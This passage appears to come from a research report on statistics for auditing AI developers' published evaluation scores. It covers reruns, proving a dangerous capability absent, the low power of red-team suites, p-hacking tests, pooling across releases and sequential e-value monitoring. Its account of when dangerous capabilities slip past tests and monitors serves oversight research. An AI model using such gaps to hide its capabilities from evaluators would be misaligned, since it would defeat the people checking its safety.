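The 20% starting figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how common reporting bias is among AI developers. If only 5% of reports were biased, a flag from the test with 20% power would raise the chance of bias to only 30%, so the flagged developer would probably be innocent.

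The false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate, because it covers only chance, and honest scores also differ because of settings. The 2024 model that scored 55% in Epoch AI's runs instead of the claimed 65% was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is missing from the table of eight because the table includes only one model per developer. Epoch AI's standard error was 3 points, so the gap would have raised a flag even though settings were the likely cause. If such differences increased the share of unbiased reports that are flagged to 10%, and the power stayed at 20%, a flag would raise the chance of bias from 20% to only 33%.

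Technical faults in a rerun mostly lower its score. When Epoch AI tested open models through different companies' servers, some servers returned errors or empty answers and others cut answers short, and Epoch's scoring counted these as failures. A faulty rerun of an ordinary benchmark therefore makes an honest developer look as if it inflated its score, while a faulty rerun of a dangerous capability evaluation can hide that the published score is too low. A tester should count the failed and truncated answers before interpreting either result.

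It also helps to look at the size of the gap instead of stopping at "flag" or "pass". The evidence for a bias of b over no bias, given a measured gap g, is the likelihood ratio

exp[(b × g − b²/2) / SE²].

GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points gives a ratio of 0.83 for a 3-point inflation, which lowers a 20% chance of such inflation to 17%. Llama 4 Maverick also passed, but its gap of 2.8 points gives a ratio of 1.64, which raises the same 20% chance to 29%. That is far too low to accuse Meta of inflating the score, but it would be odd to count the pass as evidence that the score was accurate.

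### Showing that a capability is absent

A developer's own evaluation may be too small to support the conclusion the developer draws from it, even if every number is accurate. This matters most when the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Suppose a model fails all 30 tasks in a test. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 11.6%. In general, zero successes in n independent trials rules out, at this level, any rate above

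1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n.

An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 11.6% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. A model that fails all 30 tasks in a test could therefore still be quite useful to a patient attacker.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this into a formal test in which the evaluator has to show that the success rate is below a stated safety threshold. This reverses the burden of proof in a forensic test, which presumes that the report is unbiased until the data show otherwise. A small sample therefore protects the developer in a forensic test but leaves the claim of safety unproven in theirs. They applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the power to support the policy claims based on them.

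For a threshold of 10% and an error rate of 2.5%, 30 failures in 30 tasks narrowly miss the standard, and a developer would need 36 in 36. But a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 36 tasks, and so missing the standard. With 54 tasks, the developer can allow one success and still meet the standard, and the same model would pass about 90% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, which checks the evidence as the trials come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing several capabilities at once requires a stricter standard for each, since every extra test is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe.

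Detecting differences in rare behaviour requires much larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the statistical power of eight test suites used to support safety claims. Two of the best known, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), try to provoke harmful answers. They measure a model's willingness to help rather than its ability, but the same power calculation applies to tests of ability. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. AdvBench would get an average of 5.2 harmful answers from the first and 2.6 from the second, and chance variation in such small counts would often hide the difference. Kaur puts the chance of detecting it at 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench.

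Those figures allow a 5% false-alarm rate. At 2.5%, the bell-curve formula gives about 15% and 13%. To reach 80% power, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model at the 5% rate, or 4,670 at 2.5%. The calculations assume a 1% harm rate, since few developers publish such rates. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites have enough power. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, and related prompts reduce power. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, a suite carries only 29% of the information its size suggests.

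Kaur nevertheless thinks critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks worthless. Comparing two models is harder than showing that one model's harm rate is not high. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 299 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers, so finding none on AdvBench is good evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of one in a thousand would still give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time, so the same result is poor evidence against that rate. Ruling it out to the same standard takes about 3,000 prompts.

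For severe risks, an expert campaign to draw out the harmful behaviour may be a better remedy than more prompts. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that provokes harm in one case per thousand from a dangerous model, and half as often from an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the 90% figure by trying the campaign on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

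These bounds apply only to tasks like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions. It will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attackers do not draw their problems from that set. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a stricter limit for claims about every case in a large family of problems. A model's exceptions could all be among problems the tester never tries. Without some known structure connecting the model's behaviour on different problems, a tester who sees only the answers may need about as many queries as it takes to find an exception by chance. This is a worst-case result, and real models are usually more regular. Still, a tester who sees a model fail every task tried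 cannot conclude from statistics alone that it would fail every such task.

An honest evaluation can therefore understate a capability, and an outsider who repeats the same tests will understate it too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by ranking tests by the level of danger they can reveal and taking the highest level detected as the estimate. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance of missing a threshold that the model has passed by a distance d is e^(−kd). With k = 2 and a model half a unit past the threshold, the tests miss it 37% of the time. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is usually hard to measure, so their formula is more useful for seeing how the error arises than for correcting a score.

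Reviewers who see more of a developer's reasoning can object to weak evidence directly, without a forensic test to show that anyone shaded the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

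A bias in a developer's reported score matters more the closer the model is to the threshold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers test results a good argument that a model is not dangerous when its capabilities are low enough, but says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. A 3-point bias makes no difference to the decision if a model scores 30 points below the threshold, but at 2 points below, it could determine whether the developer has to add safeguards. A check with a standard error of 2.7 points would still miss that bias four times out of five.

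## Testing the pattern of reported results when there are few reports

A tester who can't re-run a developer's evaluation may be able to compare many published results. If honest scores would fall on both sides of a threshold but nearly all the published ones fall on the favourable side, the pattern is evidence of selection. This test takes few resources and requires neither access to any model nor knowledge of its true score. But it does require many comparable results and a reliable idea of how they would look if everyone had reported honestly.

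Research on scientific publishing comes closest to meeting both conditions. Journals print thousands of p-values, and statisticians can prove a good deal about how p-values are distributed when they are reported honestly. The power of pattern tests in that field is therefore an optimistic estimate of their power on system cards.

### Stopping at a threshold and picking the best result

Researchers "p-hack" when they try several analyses and report whichever gives the most impressive p-value. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) studies how often statistical tests would detect this in a large collection of p-values. Without p-hacking, small p-values are at least as common as larger ones, and the distribution has no sudden jumps. For the usual kinds of test, the distribution also stays below certain upper bounds. The detection tests check for violations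 of these properties.

Elliott and colleagues compared two kinds of p-hacker. The first reports her preferred analysis if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Otherwise she tries others until one meets that threshold, and if none does, she reports the smallest p-value she found. A developer that repeats a dangerous capability test only when the score has crossed a threshold resembles this kind. The second kind tries every analysis and always reports the smallest p-value. A developer that always runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score, as in the specification for the 400-question biology test, resembles this second kind.

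In each simulated trial, they drew 5,000 p-values and applied the tests to those of 0.15 or less. The table gives the power of three tests when half the researchers p-hack, none of the effects they study is real, and the nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. The counting test compares the number of p-values in two narrow neighbouring bands just below 0.05, the jump test checks for a break in the distribution at 0.05, and the combined test uses the shape of the distribution together with the upper bounds.

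| What researchers vary | p-hacking method | Counting test | Jump test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | Stop at threshold | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| Control variables | Pick the best | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Instruments (variables used to isolate a causal effect) | Stop at threshold | 7% | 19% | 95% |
| Instruments | Pick the best | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| Time lags in the standard error | Stop at threshold | 22% | 15% | 22% |
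| Time lags in the standard error | Pick the best | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Grouping of data in the standard error | Stop at threshold | 9% | 24% | 22% |
| Grouping of data in the standard error | Pick the best | 4% | 5% | 4% |

When researchers pick the best result, most of these figures are no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the tests are almost useless. Picking the smallest p-value shifts the whole distribution towards zero without creating a hump or jump at 0.05. In the simplest model that Elliott and colleagues analysed, picking the best result also biases the estimated effects more than stopping at a threshold does, because the researcher keeps searching even when the first result is significant.

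*Meta tests using p-values*, Elliott's own summary, notes that surveys of published p-values tend to find little or no p-hacking. Tests this weak would tend to find the same even if p-hacking were widespread.

Suppressed results were much easier to detect in the same simulations. When a result with a p-value above 0.05 had a 10% chance of publication, the power of the combined test rose above 99% in every row of the table, including those where researchers picked the best result. However, the test could not distinguish suppression from p-hacking, and its high power depended on having thousands of results and on every true effect being zero.

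### Low power even with 1,000 studies

Real studies look for effects of different sizes, which also makes suppression harder to detect. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated collections of 100, 300 and 1,000 studies under 5,184 combinations of conditions. He varied the average effect, how much effects differed between studies, the shape of their distribution, the sample size, and the share of significant results that were false positives. In the biased conditions, he removed 70% of the non-significant results.

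He compared six tests, and none averaged close to 80% power. The two best were a "step" model and z-curve. The step model assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that every non-significant result has the same chance of being left out. Z-curve uses the significant results to estimate what share of all results should have been significant, and compares this with the reported share. Some simulations suppressed results in the way the step model assumes, while in others, the better a study's chance of reaching significance, the more likely it was to be reported.

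| False positives among significant results | Studies | Step model, matching suppression | Z-curve, matching suppression | Step model, graded suppression | Z-curve, graded suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | 100 | 38% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 58% | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| 60% | 100 | 37% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
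| 60% | 1,000 | 52% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

With 1,000 studies, graded suppression and a fifth of the significant results false, the better test missed the bias two times in three. The z-curve figures in the first two rows somewhat overstate how well it detects bias, because it also flagged 8% to 9% of unbiased collections there, above the target of 5%.

Schimmack cites two earlier simulation studies with similar results. Hedges and Vevea (1996) used at most 100 studies and found less than 25% power to detect extreme bias. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019) found that some methods could detect bias when every non-significant result was missing, but that power fell sharply when as few as 10% of those results were included. Schimmack concludes that detecting bias with fewer than 100 studies is practically impossible. His own table has an exception, the 77% in the first row, but to achieve that the analyst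 would have to know in advance how the results were suppressed.

His remedy is to estimate the bias with a confidence interval instead of reporting only whether a test found any. The upper end of the interval matters most because it shows how much bias the data cannot rule out. He reanalysed 862 results on social priming, the claim that subtle cues influence behaviour without people's awareness. The step model estimated that 38% of non-significant results were missing, with an upper limit of 49%. The z-curve estimate was 59%, with an interval from zero to 86%. A yes-or-no test based on z-curve would have found no significant bias, even though the interval shows that most of the non-significant results could be missing.

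A 95% interval is useful only if it contains the true value about 95% of the time. In Schimmack's simulations, the step model's 95% intervals contained the true amount of suppression only about half the time, while z-curve's contained it 97% of the time. Schimmack helped develop z-curve and took the simulation design from earlier work that had validated z-curve, so an independent comparison would be useful. The argument for intervals holds whichever method performs better.

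### Counting the frontier reports

The number of AI reports available depends on what counts as one. A simple rule is to count a developer if it names at least one scored test of biological or chemical capability in its report on its flagship model, and to count individual model reports the same way. A developer that says it tested for such risks but names no test does not count.

The four developers that named their biological tests in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) qualify for 2025. The institute's table and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* together cover six qualifying reports from that year, on o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each developer therefore had at least one or two qualifying releases, and possibly more, because neither comparison set out to include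 every release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. At least three of them qualify, with reports on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reports came later that year, including Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The total for both years is still far below 100 studies, the low end of Schimmack's range.

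All six of the 2025 reports include some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. No other test has a better claim to be a common yardstick, but the versions differ. The 2025 comparison with the STREAM reporting standard shows how three of them differ:

| Report | Questions | Answer format | Labelled confidence interval | Human expert score |
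|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Early version | Choose one answer | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early version | Choose one answer | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Final version | Choose all correct answers | No | Yes |

Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro share both a question set and an answer format. Of these two, only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a published confidence interval, which a tester may need to judge how far a score lies from a threshold. If the threshold is expert performance, the report must also give an expert score, and then none of the three reports is usable. A tester could fill some of these gaps, for example by taking the expert score from the test's documentation. But the experts took a harder version that required them to choose all the correct answers, so comparing them with a model that had to choose only one would make the model look better relative to the experts than it is.

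The answer format has a large effect on scores. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 when the models had to choose a single answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. o3 would therefore be above a hypothetical 50% threshold in the first format and below it in the second, even though nobody had distorted the results. Its improvement over o1 was also visible only in the second format.

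Scoring rules differ even within one developer's tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a set of tests in which a hacking task counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while tests of AI research often allowed a single attempt. Multiple-choice biology questions were scored on the most common of 32 answers. Allowing several attempts can multiply a score, as with Google's corrected RE-Bench result. Taking the most common answer can push a score close to zero if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. Pooling such scores would mainly measure differences in the scoring rules.

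Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 100,000 results on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% margin in 51.9% of cases. The reporting biases a tester might look for are often smaller than these differences.

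### Eight reports near a threshold

Scores from tests with incompatible scales can go into the same count if we record only which side of its test's threshold each score falls on. This requires each test to have a numerical threshold, and many still lack one. In the 2026 index, OpenAI cites quantitative thresholds for the tests most relevant to its Critical level in biology. But Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.7 relied heavily on expert judgement and comparison with another model, and Google described its process as holistic and led by experts.

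Suppose a tester nevertheless finds eight independent results close to their thresholds, and that honest results fall below the threshold half the time and biased ones 75% of the time. If all eight are honest, the chance that all of them fall below is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, and the chance that at least seven do is 3.5%. Because 3.5% exceeds the permitted false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the tester can raise a flag only if all eight fall below. If all eight are biased, this happens with probability 0.75⁸, so the power is about 10%.

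For n reports, the tester finds the smallest number c for which the chance of c or more honest results falling below is at most 2.5%. The power is then

Σ C(n, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n results fall below. Here are the results for several values of n:

| Reports | Results below the threshold needed for a flag | False-alarm rate | Power |
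|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No flag possible | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 30% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1% | 80% |

Power does not rise smoothly with the number of reports, because the tester can only count whole reports. With eight reports, the rule is much stricter than it needs to be, and adding a ninth triples the power. A tester with one result from each of the four developers that qualified in 2025 could not raise a flag, whatever the results were. At six reports a year, collecting thirty would take five years, even if every report came close to a threshold, and accumulating evidence for that long creates other problems.

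The 75% is also a strong assumption. Suppose true scores are spread evenly around the threshold, and a developer repeats its test until a score falls below, up to a limit of m runs. If every run stays above, it publishes the lowest. Right beside the threshold, published scores just below it will outnumber those just above by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m to 1.

Each term corresponds to a run that could have produced the published score. For example, a score just below the threshold is published from the third run only if the first two runs scored higher, and by symmetry the third run is the lowest of the three a third of the time. With up to five runs, the ratio is 2.28 to 1, so 70% of the scores right beside the threshold fall below it. The share rises to 75% when up to 11 runs are allowed, and the excess shrinks with distance from the threshold.

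A developer that always runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score leaves no such trace. All its scores move down, but where true scores are evenly spread, as many move into the range near the threshold from above as move out below. Half of the published scores in that range still fall on each side of the threshold, so the eight-report test would flag the developer 0.4% of the time, as often as an honest one. Elliott and colleagues found the same blind spot with p-values.

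Honest results might also split unevenly around a threshold. Once a developer's models have passed one threshold, the next may be well above them, so honest results can fall below it for years. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as High in biology in 2025 and placed GPT-5.5 at High but below Critical in 2026. If honest results near a threshold fell below it 60% of the time instead of 50%, the 30-report test would raise a false alarm 18% of the time. Elliott and colleagues left out "caliper" tests, which count results on either side of a cut-off, because true effects alone can put more results on one side. Using only scores very close to the threshold makes an even split more plausible but, as Schimmack points out, leaves fewer results to count.

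Several tests from the same report can't be counted as independent results to reach 30, because they share a model and much of the elicitation and so tend to rise and fall together. The 2026 index, for example, lists seven of OpenAI's own biology tests for GPT-5.5 alone. In the extreme case where eight results always landed on the same side of the threshold, all eight would fall below it half the time for an honest developer, a false-alarm rate of 50% instead of 0.4%.

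Schimmack's advice about intervals is also useful here. If four of eight results fall below their thresholds, as expected from honest reports, the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from 16% to 84%. Because that interval includes the 75% expected from biased reports, the tester can't rule out bias of that size. With 15 of 30 below, the interval would run from 31% to 69%, and the tester could rule out a bias that large.

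## Combining evidence across successive releases

A check on one report will usually miss a bias of 2 or 3 points, but a tester can combine results from a developer's successive releases. If every score the developer publishes is 2 points too high, chance errors partly cancel when the results are combined, but the 2-point bias remains. The methods come from meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine the results of separate trials.

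The tester has to choose which reports to pool. Pooling successive releases from one developer estimates that developer's average bias, while pooling reports from many developers estimates the industry's average. Suppose that one of eight developers inflates its score by 8 points, the others report honestly, and each gap has a standard error of 2.7 points. A check on the dishonest developer alone would detect the bias 84% of the time. A pooled check of all eight would detect it only 18% of the time, because the average bias would be just 1 point. If all eight inflated their scores by 3 points instead, single checks would have 20% power and the pooled check 88%.

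Testing whether one group of developers is more biased than another takes more data than estimating the overall average bias. In a medical example from *The lack of statistical power of subgroup analyses in meta-analyses*, detecting a difference between two groups of trials takes 14 trials when the true effects vary little between trials. That is more than twice as many as it takes to detect an average effect of the same size. When the effects vary a lot, detecting the difference takes 42 trials.

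### Formulas for pooling

The simplest method needs only each report's z-score and number of questions. As ter Schure and Grünwald (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis*, set it out, the combined score for k reports is

Z = Σ √nᵢ zᵢ / √(Σ nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of questions behind report i. If all the tests are the same size, this is the sum of the z-scores divided by √k. The tester flags the group if Z exceeds 1.96.

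A combined z-score doesn't show how large the bias is. For that, the tester can average the gaps gᵢ, giving each a weight wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ² so that more precise results count for more:

mean gap = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σ wᵢ).

With equal weights, the standard error of the mean is √(Σ SEᵢ²)/k.

Both methods assume that every report has the same true gap. A random-effects model drops this assumption and lets the true gaps vary around their average with a standard deviation of τ. The weights become 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²), so noisy and precise reports count more equally, and the standard error of the mean grows. To estimate τ, the tester first measures how widely the gaps scatter:

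Q = Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − mean gap)².

Chance alone would make Q about k − 1. The usual estimate of τ² is Q − (k − 1), divided by Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ, or zero if Q is less than k − 1.

Estimating τ from a few reports is unreliable. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, calculated the power of 1,991 medical meta-analyses and found that random-effects pooling reliably had more power than the individual studies only when it combined about five or more of them. With three or four reports, a tester who allows for real differences between them may gain no power by pooling.

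### Pooling the eight GPQA gaps

Weighted equally, the gaps between the eight published GPQA Diamond scores and Epoch AI's own runs average 0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.96. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5 points, and the minimum detectable average bias is 2.7 points, compared with 5.6 to 9.0 for individual models. Weighting by precision leaves the mean at 0.66 and gives an interval from −1.1 to 2.5. The combined z-score is 0.72, below the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

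Q is 2.5, below the value of about 7 expected from chance alone, so the estimate of τ is zero and the random-effects model gives the same answer as the precision-weighted mean. The low Q again suggests that Epoch AI's standard errors are too large for a comparison on shared questions.

Without the Mistral row, which is not really a self-assessment, the mean rises to 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 3.1. That row has the only large negative gap, so a tester who left it out without reporting the mean that includes it would also invite suspicion.

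The eight gaps are good evidence against a large average inflation. The odds are about 20 to 1 against the theory that every score was 3 points too high, or nearly 4 to 1 without Mistral. The gaps do not rule out an average inflation of 1 or 2 points. A pooled check this size would detect a shared 1-point bias only 18% of the time, and one developer could have inflated its score by several points without moving the average much. Pooling also would not remove a systematic error in Epoch AI's method, which would shift all eight gaps together. The gaps provide no evidence about dangerous capability scores.

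### How many releases it takes

The number of independent reports needed to detect an average bias b with 80% power is

n = (2.80 × SE / b)².

With a standard error of 2.7 points, detecting a 2-point bias requires 15 reports, and detecting a 1-point bias requires 58. A developer with two suitable releases a year would take more than seven years to produce 15.

Detecting an average bias takes more reports when the true gap varies between them. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, the SE in the formula becomes √(2.7² + 3²), or 4.0 points, and detecting a 2-point average bias takes 32 reports. The GPQA gaps suggest less variation than this, but methods differ more on dangerous capability evaluations. The figure of 32 is slightly too low because it treats the standard deviation of the true gaps as known.

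Reports from one developer are also likely to resemble each other, because the same team often uses the same software and elicitation methods. If each developer contributes m reports and any two of them have correlation ρ, the required number of reports rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five reports per developer and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.

| Assumptions | 3-point bias | 2-point bias | 1-point bias |
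|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports, SE of 2.7 points | 7 | 15 | 58 |
| Real variation of 3 points added | 15 | 32 | 128 |
| Correlation of 0.5 among five reports per developer added | 43 | 96 | 384 |

At the 2025 rate of about six qualifying reports a year, collecting 96 reports would take 16 years. More releases from the same few companies would not help much. With four developers and the assumptions in the last row, the minimum detectable average bias cannot fall below 4.0 points, however many models each developer releases, because the sample would still include only four companies.

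This correlation makes it harder to learn about the industry but not about one developer, because a persistent gap in that developer's scores is what the tester wants to find. The gap may still have an innocent cause. If the tester's software always gives scores 1 point lower than the developer's, pooling enough releases will flag an honest developer. Pooling reduces chance error but not differences in method, which have to be found and corrected.

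Independent comparisons are also scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so a tester who collects scores from many documents may count the same measurement several times.

### Checking after every release

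Few monitors would wait years before looking at the data, but checking repeatedly with an ordinary test raises the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, honest results near a threshold fall on the favourable side 50% of the time and biased ones 75% of the time. If a monitor applies the 2.5% test after every report, the chance of at least one false alarm is 6.7% within 30 reports and keeps rising towards certainty as the checks continue.

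An e-value avoids this problem. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define it as a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, which here is that the reports are honest. They explain it as a bet. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets it on each new report at odds that would be fair if the developers were honest, reinvesting whatever is left. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large profit is evidence against honesty.

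In the example, a favourable report multiplies the stake by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and an unfavourable one multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Honest reports are favourable half the time, so the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, if each bet is fair given the results so far, the chance that the running total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 2.5%, the monitor can therefore check after every report, indefinitely, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 1/0.025 = 40.

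Nine favourable reports in a row bring the total to 38.4, and a tenth brings it to 57.7, so the earliest possible alarm is after ten reports. If the reports are biased, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of

0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131

per report. Dividing ln 40, or 3.69, by 0.131 gives an average wait of about 28 reports. The true average is one or two reports longer, because the total usually jumps past 40 instead of landing on it.

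The table compares four ways of monitoring up to 30 reports.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test once, after report 30 | 2.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary test after every report | 6.7% | 86% |
| E-value with the alarm at 40 | 1.3% | 63% |
| E-value with the alarm at 25, ending at report 30 | 2.5% | 74% |

The e-value has less power than a single test at the end, but it can raise the alarm much earlier. With the alarm level at 40, a monitor would detect the bias by the 23rd report about half the time. The table also shows that 40 is stricter than necessary if the monitor will definitely stop at report 30. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes how to lower the level when the number of checks has a fixed limit, and in this example it could drop to 25. The monitor has to commit to the limit in advance, because continuing past report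 30 with the lower level would break the guarantee.

The wait also depends on how well the monitor guesses the size of the bias. If biased reports fall on the favourable side 65% of the time, a monitor who bets on 75% would need about 176 reports on average, while one who bets on 65% would need about 81. If the true rate is below 63%, the total of the monitor who bets on 75% shrinks on average even though the reports are biased. A total that stays low is therefore evidence against the bias the monitor bet on, but not proof of honesty. Ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) recommend in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* betting on the smallest effect worth detecting, because the bet still works well if the true effect is larger.

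The same approach works for measured gaps. The likelihood ratio that compares a bias of b with no bias is an e-value, so the monitor can multiply the ratios from successive releases. To estimate the bias as well, the monitor needs a wider interval. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes intervals that remain valid however often someone updates them. They extend about three standard errors on each side instead of two, so the GPQA interval of −1.2 to 2.5 points would widen to about −2.2 to 3.6. Ter Schure and colleagues consider this wasteful when the set of studies is complete and nobody chose its members in light of earlier results. A one-off comparison of eight models can use the ordinary interval, but a tally that grows with each release should use the wider one.

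A monitor who follows several developers can keep a separate total for each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining such totals. Multiplying them works best when many developers are biased. If four developers are all biased as in the example, the product reaches 40 after about 28 reports in all, or seven each. If only one of the four is biased, the honest developers' losses cancel its gains, so averaging works better. The biased developer's total then has to reach about 160 to bring the average to 40, which takes about 39 of its reports. The monitor therefore has to choose between multiplying and averaging before seeing the results, based on whether it suspects the whole industry or one unknown company.

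Multiplying bets together is valid only if each bet is fair given the results before it, and correlated reports can violate this condition. In the extreme case where eight honest results always fall on the same side as each other, the total would reach 25.6 half the time and average 12.8 instead of 1. A monitor should combine related results from one release into a single bet.

### What can go wrong over a long series

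| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed methods | The gap jumps when either side adopts new software, a new grader or new questions | Test an older model with both methods and correct for the shift, or start a new series |
| Saturated tests | Scores close to 0% or 100% | Decide in advance which range of scores counts, and move to a harder test |
| Omitted results | A release lacks a result that earlier releases had | List the expected results before each release and count the missing ones |
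| Reports chosen because they looked suspicious | The series starts with an unusually large gap | Check every release, or leave out the report that prompted the check |
| A bias that changes sign | The average gap is near zero but Q is large | Record gaps by whether they favour the developer, and test in both directions |

A change of method may go unnoticed because reports rarely give the settings used. *Evaluation Cards* found that 94% of the results it collected omitted the setting for how random answers are, and 96% omitted the limit on answer length. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties reported 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

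Some changes matter little. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) replaced the AI model that graded a set of cybersecurity tests with another company's model, and none of the nine tested models' scores moved by more than 0.22 points. But a grader's errors can matter more in a long series, because they do not cancel out as chance errors do. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that statistical tests on uncorrected AI grades produce too many false positives, even when the AI agrees closely with human graders. He recommends having people grade a sample of the answers, then using their grades to estimate the AI's error and correct the scores. His software requires at least 15 human-graded answers.

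Bias can be hard to detect on saturated tests because the scores have little room to move, and the same is true of dangerous capability scores near zero. A developer whose model's true score is 97% can inflate the result by at most 3 points. Weighting releases by precision makes this worse because scores near 100% also have small standard errors. On a 198-question test, a model that scores 97% would receive more than six times the weight of one that scores 75%. As models improve, the releases that provide the least information about inflation would come to dominate the average.

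When a developer withholds results, a series of published scores may reveal the bias only slowly. If honest testing puts half of a developer's results on each side of a threshold, and the developer withholds half of the unfavourable ones, two-thirds of the published results would be favourable. A monitor using the 75% bet would need about 94 published results on average, or about 125 releases, to raise the alarm. A monitor with a list of expected results would notice much sooner that a quarter of them were missing.

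The choice of reports to check can create an apparent bias even if every score is reported honestly. Ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) demonstrate this with a "Gold Rush" example in which there is no real effect and nobody hides any data. Researchers always follow up a significant positive result, never a significant negative one, and seldom anything else. Among series that reach five studies, the average combined z-score is 2.0, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Most series that began with an unremarkable result stopped before then.

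Something similar would happen if an outside tester re-ran a developer's next model only when the last gap looked suspicious. E-values remain valid when earlier results determine whether the checks continue. They are not valid when a monitor picks the developer with the worst record out of many and presents its total as if it were the only one observed. The monitor should either average the totals of all the developers it looked at or restart the chosen developer's total at 1 with the next release.

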